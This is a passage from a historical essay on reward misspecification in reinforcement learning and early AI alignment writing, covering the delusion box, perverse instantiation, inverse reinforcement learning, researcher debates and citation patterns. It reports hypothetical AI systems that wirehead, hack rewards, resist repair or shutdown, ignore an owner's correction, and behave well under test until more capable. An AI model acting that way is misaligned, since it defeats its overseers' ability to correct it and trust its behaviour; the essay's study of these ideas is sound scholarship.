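- **The knowledge-seeker** wants to rule out as many theories of the world as it can. The output of its own program tells it nothing about the world beyond the box, so it has no lasting use for the box.

None of these agents knows at the start that the box exists. Let p be the reinforcement learner's estimate of the probability that it does, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than p. Not using it is worth less than pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

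p > 1 / (2 − r)

The threshold is two-thirds for r = 0.5 and about 0.91 for r = 0.9. An agent that earns a good honest reward needs to be more confident in the box before it gives that reward up, but a small shortfall in reward is enough to make it switch eventually.

The goal-seeker will choose the box even when it is much less likely to work, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If the box can display success in 3 steps and real success takes 10, a chance just over 2⁻⁷, or less than one percent, that the box will work is enough. Replacing reward with a fixed goal is not enough to prevent wireheading, because false observations can satisfy a goal defined by observations. Dewey's utility functions can also depend on the agent's actions, so a designer could in principle give a low score to histories in which the agent reprograms its inputs, but would have to know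 how to recognise those histories.

Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents resemble the agents with the two lamps. The prediction-seeker in effect builds itself a reliable switch, while the knowledge-seeker is closer to Schmidhuber's agent that seeks improvement. The random lamp cannot distract the knowledge-seeker, but only because Ring and Orseau assumed that every world is a program whose output is determined by the agent's actions, which rules out true randomness.

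In the second half of the paper, the world can also alter the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box gets a reward of 1 at every step while its code stays intact and, in the case Ring and Orseau analysed, 0 once something replaces the code. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The wireheaded machine still reasons, still receives information about the world, and has a strong interest in preventing anyone from repairing it, so wireheading does not make it harmless.

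Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for AGI, in the sense that it would do what it was designed to do. An agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to spare people who get in the way of an informative experiment, and their paper does not discuss this.

Hibbard accepted the problem and proposed a different solution in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012): the agent should calculate its utility from its model of the world and not directly from its observations. Falsifying an observation then gains the agent nothing, because its model includes the fact that it did so. The argument is the same as for Omohundro's chess machine, and it requires an accurate model. Hibbard replied that inaccurate models cause simpler and more serious failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may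 get shot while drying their hair.

The worry about where an AI's reward is stored has lasted much longer than the mathematics of ideal agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the computer storing an AI's rewards is part of that AI's environment, even if the theory assumes otherwise. An AI that had no opportunity to tamper with the computer in training could still reason about the possibility later, and come to see its past rewards as having come from that computer.

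### Why the danger might grow

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a wide audience. He used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine satisfies its stated goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In his examples, a machine told to make us smile paralyses our facial muscles into permanent grins, and one told to make us happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. A machine that aims to maximise its own future reward signal seizes the signal and holds it at the maximum. Like Ring and Orseau, Bostrom thought such a machine would remain active, since it could use more resources to protect its reward from interruption.

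Nick Bostrom's most useful example is an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, and it becomes more helpful as it becomes more capable, so the project seems to be going well. Eventually the AI becomes able to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. No test of the weaker system would have revealed the problem, because it had no better option than to behave as intended.

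Dewey stated the general claim the same year, in "Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle". He argued that as reinforcement learners become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes harder and more important. Sorg conjectured the reverse, that a separate reward loses its advantage as an agent's limits disappear, but he assumed that the objective was correct.

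Getting the reward right might become harder as agents have more actions to choose from and act over more steps. A perfect maximiser takes whichever sequence of actions earns the most reward, so the reward works only if the intended behaviour earns more than every unintended one. An agent with two possible actions at each of five steps has at most 32 sequences, and a designer can check them all. An agent with a hundred possible actions at each of fifty steps has 10¹⁰⁰, which is too many to check. Getting the reward right also matters more for an autonomous agent, because nobody is watching closely enough to step in.

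This is an argument about the worst case. It doesn't show how often a real learning algorithm would find the bad sequence, and a more capable system might be easier to instruct in other ways. Dewey presented the paper at a 2014 AAAI symposium at Stanford, *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, where Richard Loosemore argued against this whole line of thought in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. Loosemore argued that people who imagine a superintelligence covering the world in smiley faces are using a strange definition of intelligence, because a machine that clever would surely know that nobody meant this.

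*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the standard reply, which is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A machine can therefore understand what its makers meant without wanting to do it. The review also cites a 2015 exchange between the computer scientist Ernest Davis and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Davis suggested telling the AI to do nothing that a list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of, since it could read about them. Bensinger answered that the difficult part is making the AI care about the instruction, and that its makers have to do this before it is clever enough to understand what it reads.

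Bensinger's reply holds for a machine whose designers fix its goal before it understands much. It is weaker if the machine learns concepts first and its designers then train it to act on them. Even then, the training has to pick out the right concept, which was Yudkowsky's point about smiles.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Russell's interest in unknown rewards began with animal behavior. In a 1998 paper, "Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments", he observed that researchers who model an animal as a reinforcement learner usually guess its reward function. A model of a foraging bee might assume that the reward depends on the amount of nectar in each flower. But a bee may also care about distance, time and the risk from predators, and nobody knows how it weighs them. Russell proposed inferring the reward function from what the animal does.

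Ng and Russell's "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000) added a practical reason to infer rewards from behaviour. Someone building an agent may have only a rough idea of which reward would produce the desired behaviour, but may be able to show the agent an expert performing the task. Most work on imitation copied the expert's policy, but Ng and Russell wanted to recover the reward, which they considered a more concise and transferable description of the task.

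The difficulty, as with the shaping theorem, is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose an expert in the five-square corridor always walks down, with γ = 0.9. Let the reward be b for entering the bottom square, t for entering the top one and 0 otherwise. From A, the top is one move away and the bottom is three, so walking down is optimal if b is not negative and

t ≤ 0.81b

The pairs (b = 1, t = 0), (b = 1, t = 0.8) and (b = 1, t = −5) all satisfy this condition. So does b = t = 0, since an agent that never gets any reward loses nothing by walking down. To choose among such solutions, Ng and Russell picked the reward under which an agent would lose the most reward by departing from the expert's behaviour, with a penalty for large rewards to keep the answer simple.

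Their choice is sensible, but it can still turn out to be wrong when the environment changes. If someone blocks the bottom square, an agent with t = 0.8 will leave by the top, while an agent with t = −5 will wander between the middle squares forever. We could not have learned from the expert's behaviour in the open corridor which of these the expert would want.

Ng and Russell presented the unknown reward as a scientific question and an engineering obstacle, not as a danger. By 2014, Russell was using the same idea to warn that a system's objective "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race" (quoted in Taylor and colleagues, 2016). He added that a sufficiently capable system would try to preserve itself and acquire resources to succeed at its task, much as Omohundro had argued. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he dismissed spontaneously evil machines as a vanishingly unlikely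 distraction and asked how people could keep control of systems of any level of intelligence. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) argued for studying such questions.

Russell now thought that a machine should infer people's preferences to serve them, and that this required two changes to the original method. First, the machine must not adopt the person's reward as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want some itself. Second, the machine should remain uncertain about what the person wants, because uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction.

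Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 0.4 chance of being worth −1. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.2. If the robot waits, and the owner switches it off only when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting.

This resembles Dewey's value learner and the machine Yudkowsky described in 2001, which treats its programmers' words as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) later applied the idea to the written reward itself. The off-switch example depends on the owner recognizing a bad plan. If the owner often makes mistakes, a fairly confident robot may do better by ignoring the owner, even by the owner's standards.

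### Ideal agents and missing experiments

Much of this work drew the objection that its agents could not exist. Welch said that no practical AI could decide by predicting every possible future several steps ahead, and that real learners pick whatever has worked before in similar situations. Tyler answered that a machine could predict at a more abstract level and need not reconsider its plans at every moment. Ring and Orseau argued that ideal agents are useful for studying the limits of agents that computers can run, because only an agent that no computer can run is guaranteed to find the best strategy.

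Their defence supports the conclusion that, if an ideal agent enters the delusion box, greater intelligence alone will not keep an agent out of it. It does not establish whether a particular limited agent will ever discover the box, or whether training will give that agent the aim assumed in the theory.

Loosemore argued in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* that nearly all the dangerous machines in these scenarios rely on reinforcement learning to control everything they do. He thought the method could not scale to that, because plans in a realistic world can span years and the number of possible plans explodes. If he was right, nobody could build the machines in these scenarios by that method, though a different kind of machine could still have a badly specified goal.

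Others doubted that machines would become capable enough to matter. Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that faster computers need not become smarter than people, since a dog would not beat a decent human at chess however fast it thought. He also saw no reason for self-improvement to take off at the human level in particular. Everitt and colleagues countered with Bostrom's argument that a machine thinking a million times faster than a person could do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. They also argued that the problem was worth studying even if the dispute remained unsettled, just as cities put up earthquake-safe buildings even where an earthquake is unlikely.

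The objection that these writers had no experiments was harder to answer. In the texts below, no author reported building an agent that misbehaved, so the table omits that test and covers the other four.

| | Noted that a reward or goal can miss | Formalised the gap | Offered a remedy | Said that the danger grows with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1998 | Only for models of animals | No | Infer the reward | No |
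| Ng and Russell, 2000 | Yes | Yes, with the reward as an unknown | Infer it from an expert | No |
| Hibbard, 2001 | Yes, but not of his own plan | No | Reward for human happiness | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Yes | No | Treat instructions as evidence | Yes |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Yes | No | Goals about the world, carefully designed | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Dewey, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Value learning | Yes |
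| Ring and Orseau, 2011 | Yes | Yes | A knowledge-seeking agent | Implied |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes | Only by adopting Dewey's formula | Several, including value learning | Yes |
| Dewey, 2014 | Yes | In part | In part | Yes |

Among early alignment writers, Ring and Orseau came closest to citing a documented reward failure when they remarked that a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will learn to turn in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm had published a detailed account of this kind of failure in 1998, but Ring and Orseau gave it only one sentence before turning to the mathematics.

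### Concrete problems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most at Google or OpenAI, recast the worry for people who trained machine learning systems. It dealt with accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

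"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot's reward mentions only moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase on the way, because the designer did not think to mention the vase. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may disable its vision. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it may make more. The designer may also know what a clean office looks like but be unable to check the robot's work often enough to train it. Even with the right objective, the robot may do damage while experimenting or behave badly in a building unlike the one it trained in.

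"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces reward hacking to several ordinary causes and includes wireheading among them. An agent usually sees only part of the world, so designers base its reward on what it perceives rather than on the actual state of the world. A measure that tracks success under normal conditions can stop tracking it when an agent optimizes it heavily. More complicated programs also have more bugs for an agent to exploit.

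Their argument that the problem would grow was more modest than Bostrom's. Researchers were building more complex agents, putting them in more complex environments and giving them more autonomy, all of which give agents more opportunities to exploit a faulty reward. This argument doesn't require machines to surpass people. It also leaves out most of what the earlier writers feared, such as a machine's interest in its own survival.

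"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed many partial remedies, including capping the reward, combining several rewards, and adding tripwires, which are deliberate weaknesses that alert the designers if an agent exploits them. It also suggested adding Ring and Orseau's delusion box to standard reinforcement learning environments to see whether an ordinary agent would use it. The paper offered no general formal account of the gap between the reward and what designers intended, and it presented no failed agent of its own, although Clark and Amodei published the boat race example six months later.

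## Statements: what reinforcement learning researchers said about danger

Some people in reinforcement learning stated their views on dangerous machines in a textbook, on a panel, in interviews and in the press. Ng and his colleagues took the base reward as given, and Sorg set mistaken objectives aside, but we can't infer their views on danger from those choices.

### One textbook, twenty years apart

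Sutton and Barto wrote the field's standard textbook and revised it twenty years later, after Bostrom's book and the boat race. Comparing the two editions helps separate what they wrote early on from what they added once the warnings were well known.

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998) already gave the basic warning that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished". Sutton and Barto explained that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if it meant losing the game.

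They also set an exercise on the subject, in which a robot receives a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After a while it stops getting better at escaping. Students have to say what is going wrong, and whether they have "effectively communicated" to the robot what they want. The answer is that an escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand both return 1, so the reward doesn't favor a faster escape. With a reward of −1 per step, the two escapes would return −10 and −10,000.

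The first edition touches on wireheading. Sutton and Barto wrote that an agent should not be able to "simply decree that the reward has been received", so they placed the source of reward outside the agent. Their general rule was that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. This boundary, like the one in Barto's later diagrams, is only a modelling convention.

The second edition, which Sutton and Barto published in 2018, went considerably further.

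| | 1998 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding subgoals | A warning, with the chess example | The warning again, with advice to leave the reward alone and give the agent a first guess at the value function |
| Finding a good reward | No separate section | A section on designing rewards by trial and error, by inference from an expert, or by automatic search |
| Unexpected ways to earn reward | Only as failures at the task | Possibly "undesirable, or even dangerous" |
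| Safety in the physical world | No separate section | One of six open issues, and among the most pressing |
| AI and society | No separate section | A closing section on benefits and dangers |

Sutton and Barto's new section on rewards covers the work of Singh, Sorg and their colleagues, including the finding that an agent's goal should not always be the same as its designer's. They describe the search for a good reward as using a score "intended to encode the designer's true goal", but do not discuss there what happens if the score fails to encode it.

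Sutton and Barto took up a closely related problem in the closing section of the second edition of *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. They wrote that anyone with experience of reinforcement learning has probably seen a system find unexpected ways to get a lot of reward. They retold Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the house. They also cited Bostrom and quoted a 1964 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, about wishes that come true too literally. The book's cover is based on a well-known example, the trajectories of Randløv's simulated bicycle, but the section does not mention that the bicycle rode in circles.

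Sutton and Barto called misfiring rewards "hardly a new problem". The first edition, from 1998, partly supports them, since it includes the chess program and the maze. But the worst outcome in its passage on goals and rewards is a lost game, and the passage does not mention Wiener's warning, which was already 34 years old. By their own account, they had long known that rewards can misfire, but the book did not discuss the danger to people until later.

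In 2018 they still tied the danger to the agent's situation and did not argue that it grows with the agent's capability. They wrote that careful reward design is essential if an agent will act in the real world where nobody can check its actions or easily interrupt it. This would apply even to a weak agent if it were in charge of a chemical plant.

### An ordinary engineering matter

Sutton and Barto offered some reassurance in the same pages by noting that engineers have used optimisation for hundreds of years, mostly to good effect, and have learned to limit its risks, for example by adding constraints or optimising several objectives at once. Control engineers have always had to deal with controllers that could wreck an aircraft or a chemical process, and they rely on careful modelling, extensive testing and stability theory. Sutton and Barto wanted researchers to adapt these methods to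 learning agents.

Barto had made a similar argument in the conclusion of his 2012 chapter on intrinsic motivation. He granted that giving machines this kind of motivation might remind people of science-fiction stories in which autonomous robots turn dangerous. He replied that people already depend on essentially autonomous systems, such as the power grid, and that these systems seriously lack competence. He argued that as machines take on more roles in which nobody can unplug them, competent autonomy becomes essential for preventing catastrophic breakdowns.

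This is a good answer to the worry that a system will lack competence, as when a power grid cannot cope with a storm. The early alignment writers worried about a machine that copes very well while pursuing the wrong goal, and more competence would make that machine worse. Barto did address goals in his last sentence on the subject, where he proposed intrinsic motivations "carefully crafted to embody desirable standards". But the chapter ends without explaining how to craft them, which is the whole difficulty of specification.

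In March 2025, Barto and Sutton won the Turing Award. Barto told the *Financial Times* that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was not good engineering practice, and compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. His standard had not changed since the second edition of their textbook, but he now thought AI companies were failing to meet it.

Whether the engineering view is adequate depends on how well engineers can predict an agent's later behaviour from tests. Bostrom's AI that wants to make its sponsor happy would pass every early test. Sutton and Barto came close to this point when they wrote that designers will not know how closely an agent will fulfil their wishes "until its learning is complete". But they also wanted agents to keep learning in the real world, where learning may never be complete. An aircraft controller that adapts within known limits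 is much easier to certify than an agent that can keep acquiring new skills.

### Distance

The most common reason researchers gave for not worrying was that powerful AI was a long way off. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its members conferred by email and phone for some months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

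Horvitz and Selman (2009), in the interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, contrasted the panel's meeting with the biologists' meeting. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace AI scientists found somewhat disappointing. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. Its members agreed that more research into verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable, so as to "minimize unexpected outcomes". That research could easily cover specification risk, but the report does not discuss rewards or badly chosen goals.

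Bart Selman of Cornell, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, looked back on it about five years later in his slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*. He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, and he attributed this mainly to machines starting to see and hear. Researchers had developed planning and reinforcement learning on the assumption that something else would supply the perception, and machine perception was now becoming available. If he was right, researchers changed their minds because AI had progressed, and new arguments about goals had little to do with it.

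Reinforcement learning researchers had another reason to think the danger was remote. Barto recalled in a 2019 article, *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, that the field stayed "on the margin of AI until relatively recently". A researcher whose best agents operated on a 6×6 grid could reasonably doubt that later agents would soon outwit people.

Michael Littman has discussed the dangers of AI more than almost anyone else in the field. He simulated evolving and learning creatures with Ackley in 1991 and later became a professor at Brown University. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who was writing for the community blog LessWrong, asked him when machines would reach roughly human-level intelligence. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman gave a 10 percent chance by 2050, 50 percent by 2062 and 90 percent by 2112. Readers noticed that the dates were oddly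 bunched, and he admitted that the first was mostly a joke, based on extending a graph about an unrelated problem in computer science. Progress since then has been much faster than he estimated.

Littman put the chance that a human-level machine would make itself vastly superhuman at essentially zero within days and 1 percent within five years. He thought intelligence comes from experimenting with the world and seeing what works, so a machine cannot gain much of it by studying itself. One reader replied that a machine could be dangerous without humanlike intelligence, just as it could play chess without it.

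In January 2015, Littman made a more technical case against an intelligence explosion in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*. He argued that faster computers cost more and more to manufacture and that physics limits how fast a transistor can switch. He also argued that many of the problems we associate with intelligence are NP-complete, which means that nobody has found an algorithm for them that stays fast as the problems get larger. He included factoring large numbers, although nobody had shown that it is NP-complete. People get by, he wrote, because "we cheat" by building a simplified model of the part of the world that interests us and putting up with its errors.

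The point about cheating weakens his argument. If people manage without exact solutions, machines can too, and a machine with better approximations than ours would have an advantage even if it could not solve the problems exactly. His point about manufacturing is stronger, because a program would still need factories, however good its designs were.

None of this bears on whether a goal is right. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could knock over a vase because its goal was badly specified, even without an intelligence explosion. Littman recognized the distinction when it was put to him. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, he said that getting better at specifying what we care about was a great research problem and that he was working on it himself. But he did not expect the work to help with the long-term danger, because nobody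 knew what human-level AI would look like.

Kaufman then asked what Littman would work on if he believed that existing methods needed only a lot more engineering. Littman had trouble imagining this because it was so far from what he believed. He thought loss of control would probably still not be among the most urgent problems, but he was not at all sure. His confidence that other problems were more urgent therefore depended largely on how far he thought existing methods still had to go.

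### The messengers

Littman told Kruel that after every demonstration of a learning robot, however innocuous, somebody asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He compared the question to "Have you stopped beating your wife?" and said it ended all useful discussion of the research. He wanted the public to have enough technical background to ask better questions, instead of relying on scientists to assure them that everything was fine.

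The AAAI panel had reacted similarly. Horvitz and Selman grouped the concerns with popular novels and films, and reported a suggestion that scientists should explain to people why the radical outcomes were unlikely. Selman wrote more frankly in his later slides that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had seemed alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. His recollection fits the 2009 document well, so hindsight does not seem to have distorted it much.

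In 2015, Littman wrote his article in response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, whose members included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He acknowledged that many of his esteemed colleagues had signed the letter, but the press's interpretation annoyed him. He thought the press took phrases such as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" as an admission that researchers might be building something uncontrollable and were "asleep at the wheel".

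That phrase fairly summarizes the routine advice that Sutton and Barto's textbook had given students since 1998, but it looked like an alarm in an open letter signed by celebrities.

Some of this distrust was an objection to method. Littman told Kaufman that the AI risk community was making deductions that were consistent with one another, but nobody was testing them against the world. He said that since nobody could tell whether this was progress, it probably wasn't. Asked whether he meant the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said its work was one example of the approach he doubted, though he did not want to single it out.

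This was largely true of the writing up to 2014. But many of the tests would have been easy to run. Researchers could have added a delusion box to Singh's grid of food and water and seen whether an ordinary Q-learning agent would use it. The reinforcement learning researchers had the simulators and years of practice in running them. Each group could reasonably think that the other should have run the tests.

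### Whether people should stay in control

A few prominent researchers disagreed more fundamentally with the early alignment writers. Kruel asked whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before building it. Littman said no, because he thought it was impossible. He said that "humans aren't even provably friendly to us", despite thousands of years of practice at negotiating with them.

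Schmidhuber, answering Kruel the same year, also thought that attempts to guarantee friendly machines were doomed, but for another reason. Once someone published a practical recipe for self-improving AI, many people would give it many different goals, some in conflict with human goals. Physics and the supply of resources would then determine which goals spread, and the survivors would decide afterwards which values had been good. He expected some machines to pursue goals harmful to people.

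Sutton went further in a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", arguing that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this without fearing it. On that view, a machine that stops serving its makers has not necessarily malfunctioned. This is hard to reconcile with the tone of the 2018 textbook, which describes ensuring that an agent's goal is "attuned to our own" as a remaining challenge. However, Sutton wrote the textbook with a co-author, and it was published five years before the talk.

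In 2025, Sutton and David Silver proposed a scheme for rewards that serve people. A critic responded with an essay called *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

Littman took a third position in *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a podcast from the Canadian AI institute Amii. "Programs are not in charge, they're programs," he said. People decide whether to run a program, but the early alignment writers were asking how much control that gives them once it is running.

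### Who was asked, and what

Testimony like this comes from people who were invited to speak and chose to. According to Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, Kruel ran his interviews from 2011 to 2013. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 names, including AI researchers, a mathematician and a historian. Littman, Schmidhuber and Orseau (who had just published the delusion box paper with Ring) are on the list, but Sutton, Barto, Singh, Lewis and Sorg are not.

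The wording of Kruel's questions also mattered. He asked about dates, extinction, self-modification within hours, and provable friendliness. None of his standard questions mentioned rewards or asked whether a machine might do the wrong thing because someone had specified its goal badly. A researcher who had seen that happen many times could truthfully dismiss the whole list. An editor of LessWrong's page on the series evidently thought the questions invited dismissal, and for a time the page called the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out".

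The questions still left room for very different answers. Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter and had recently co-founded DeepMind, told Kruel that the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5 percent or 50, and that he doubted anybody had a good estimate. Littman answered the extinction question with "epsilon", a mathematical term for an arbitrarily small positive number. Both men worked on reinforcement learning, so neither answer can be taken as the field's view.

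Some press reports relied on even less evidence. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) describes an article about what "actual AI researchers" thought, as opposed to Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. The article drew on the views of Littman and three of his peers.

The AAAI panel was larger and more distinguished. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, who had already helped prove the shaping theorem and develop inverse reinforcement learning. Ng was as well placed as anyone there to point out that a correct algorithm can maximise an incorrect reward, but the interim report does not record who said what. The panel did not include Russell or any of the early alignment writers.

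A summary of "overall" scepticism can also hide disagreement. David McAllester, who chaired the panel's group on long-term concerns, later wrote in an email that many people had supported the wording about the low likelihood of radical outcomes. He himself thought an AI "chain reaction" in the next few decades should not be dismissed, and added that he was trying his hardest to make it happen.

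## Citations: who read whom

Researchers compile reference lists when they write their papers, mostly without thinking about what the lists reveal. The lists therefore don't depend on later memory, as interviews do, or hide who thought what, as a panel's summary can. They show only the works the researchers thought worth mentioning, usually far fewer than they had read.

This section draws on the reference lists of five works. Two are by reward-design researchers, the 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues on where rewards come from and Sorg's 2011 thesis. The other three are by people who were worried about badly specified goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues, describes a game in which a robot works for a person whose reward function it doesn't know. The same four researchers wrote *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) with Smitha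 Milli. The last is a 2018 review of AGI safety research by Everitt and colleagues.

The table shows whether the first two lists include works that warn about advanced AI, and whether the other three include works on intrinsic motivation, shaping or the origin of reward.

| List | Entries | Works on the other group's subject |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 2009 | 14 | None |
| Sorg, 2011 | 87 | None |
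| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | 26 | None |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017 | 24 | Two, which supply a definition of the designer's problem |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2018 | About 210 | None |

### What each side could have cited

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. In 2009 there was little to cite apart from Omohundro's paper and the work of Yudkowsky and Hibbard, none of it from the main machine learning conferences. Dewey's paper and the delusion box paper came out in the same year as Sorg's thesis. Singh and colleagues also had only six pages, and wrote at one point that space did not permit more detail.

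In 1960, Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that if we cannot easily interfere with a machine once it is running, we need to make sure its purpose is the one "which we really desire". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues opened their 2016 paper with this passage and called it one of the earliest explanations of the problem. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Sorg cited it, although Sorg finished his thesis half a century after it appeared and had room to include it.

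By 2016, alignment researchers had much more reward design work to cite. Sorg, Singh and Lewis had presented their method for adjusting an agent's reward at NIPS in 2010, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game at the same conference six years later. An obscure venue therefore cannot explain why the later paper does not cite the earlier one.

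Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took their example of a bad reward from a general AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In this hypothetical example, a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump and clean up the same dirt over and over. Randløv and Alstrøm had already reported a real agent with a very similar fault in a 1998 paper on learning to ride a bicycle. Sorg cited that paper, but it appears on none of the three later reference lists.

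Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew on management and economics for the general problem of one party's goals differing from another's. They cited Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" and work on the principal–agent problem, in which an employer chooses incentives so that an employee will maximise the employer's profit. They pointed out that, unlike an employee, a machine has only the desires its makers put in. They wrote that if we could describe the correct reward function, we could program it into the agent.

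Singh and Sorg's foraging bird had the correct reward, one for each worm eaten, and did worse than a bird that moved at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could rightly reply that the bird was incompetent, not misaligned. But their sentence suggests that knowing the right reward is enough to get the right behaviour, and for a limited agent it often isn't. Citing either Singh or Sorg would probably have led them to word it more carefully.

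### Works in common

Two papers can draw on the same sources without citing each other. The next table shows how many works each pair of reference lists shares, with different editions or versions counted separately.

| | Sorg, 2011 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017 | Everitt and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 2009 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
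| Sorg, 2011 | | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | | | 3 | 3 |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017 | | | | 7 |

The safety review shares seven of the 24 works cited in *Inverse Reward Design* but only two of the 87 cited in Sorg's thesis, even though a longer list has more chances to overlap. Those two are Sutton and Barto's textbook and Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning.

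Ng and Russell's paper is the only work that appears on four of the five reference lists; only Singh and colleagues do not cite it. The 1999 shaping paper is on both reward-design lists but none of the other three, although it deals with rewards that lead agents astray, a topic that seems relevant to both groups.

Sorg and the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues both cite the same three works, all about inferring rewards from behaviour. Sorg cited them in a single sentence of his introduction, right after his example of the car that drives on the shoulder. At that point he set aside the problem that the 2016 paper addresses.

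### Counting people instead of subjects

The groups look less separate if we count citations by author. Sorg cited four works that Russell wrote or co-wrote, including the shaping paper and a 1995 paper with Devika Subramanian on agents that do as well as their limits allow. But Russell had not started to warn about advanced AI by 2011, so these citations did not link the groups then.

Everitt and colleagues cited several reward-design researchers for their other work, including a 2016 paper by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman on reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions. They also cited Schmidhuber for his 2007 chapter on self-improving machines, not for his work on curiosity. They traced the argument that an agent should not want to change its own goals back to at least that chapter and Omohundro's 2008 paper.

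Schmidhuber belonged to the reward-design group and also contributed to the kind of theory that alignment writers used. He did not say in his early papers on curiosity that the danger grows with capability, but the review credits him with part of the later theory of advanced agents.

Everitt and colleagues also cited the 1998 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, as a general reference for reinforcement learning, which they called the most promising framework for building AGI. That edition contains the warning about the chess program that takes pieces and loses the game, but for examples of misaligned rewards in their review, they used the boat race and recent collections. A citation count would include this as a link between the two groups, but the citation doesn't show that anyone used the textbook's advice about rewards.

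### What a missing citation can mean

In some cases we can confirm that researchers knew the works they left out of these lists, so an omission does not show that they were unaware of a work.

The clearest case is Russell's. He was one of three authors of the shaping paper and also co-wrote the 2016 and 2017 papers, neither of which cites it. He obviously had not forgotten it, but neither later paper is about adding bonuses to speed up learning, so he and his colleagues had no particular reason to cite it.

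Sorg did not cite Ackley and Littman's 1991 simulation of creatures that evolve and learn. In a 2009 paper with Barto, his two supervisors, Singh and Lewis, had discussed the simulation as a forerunner of their own work. Sorg cited that paper, so he very likely knew about the simulation.

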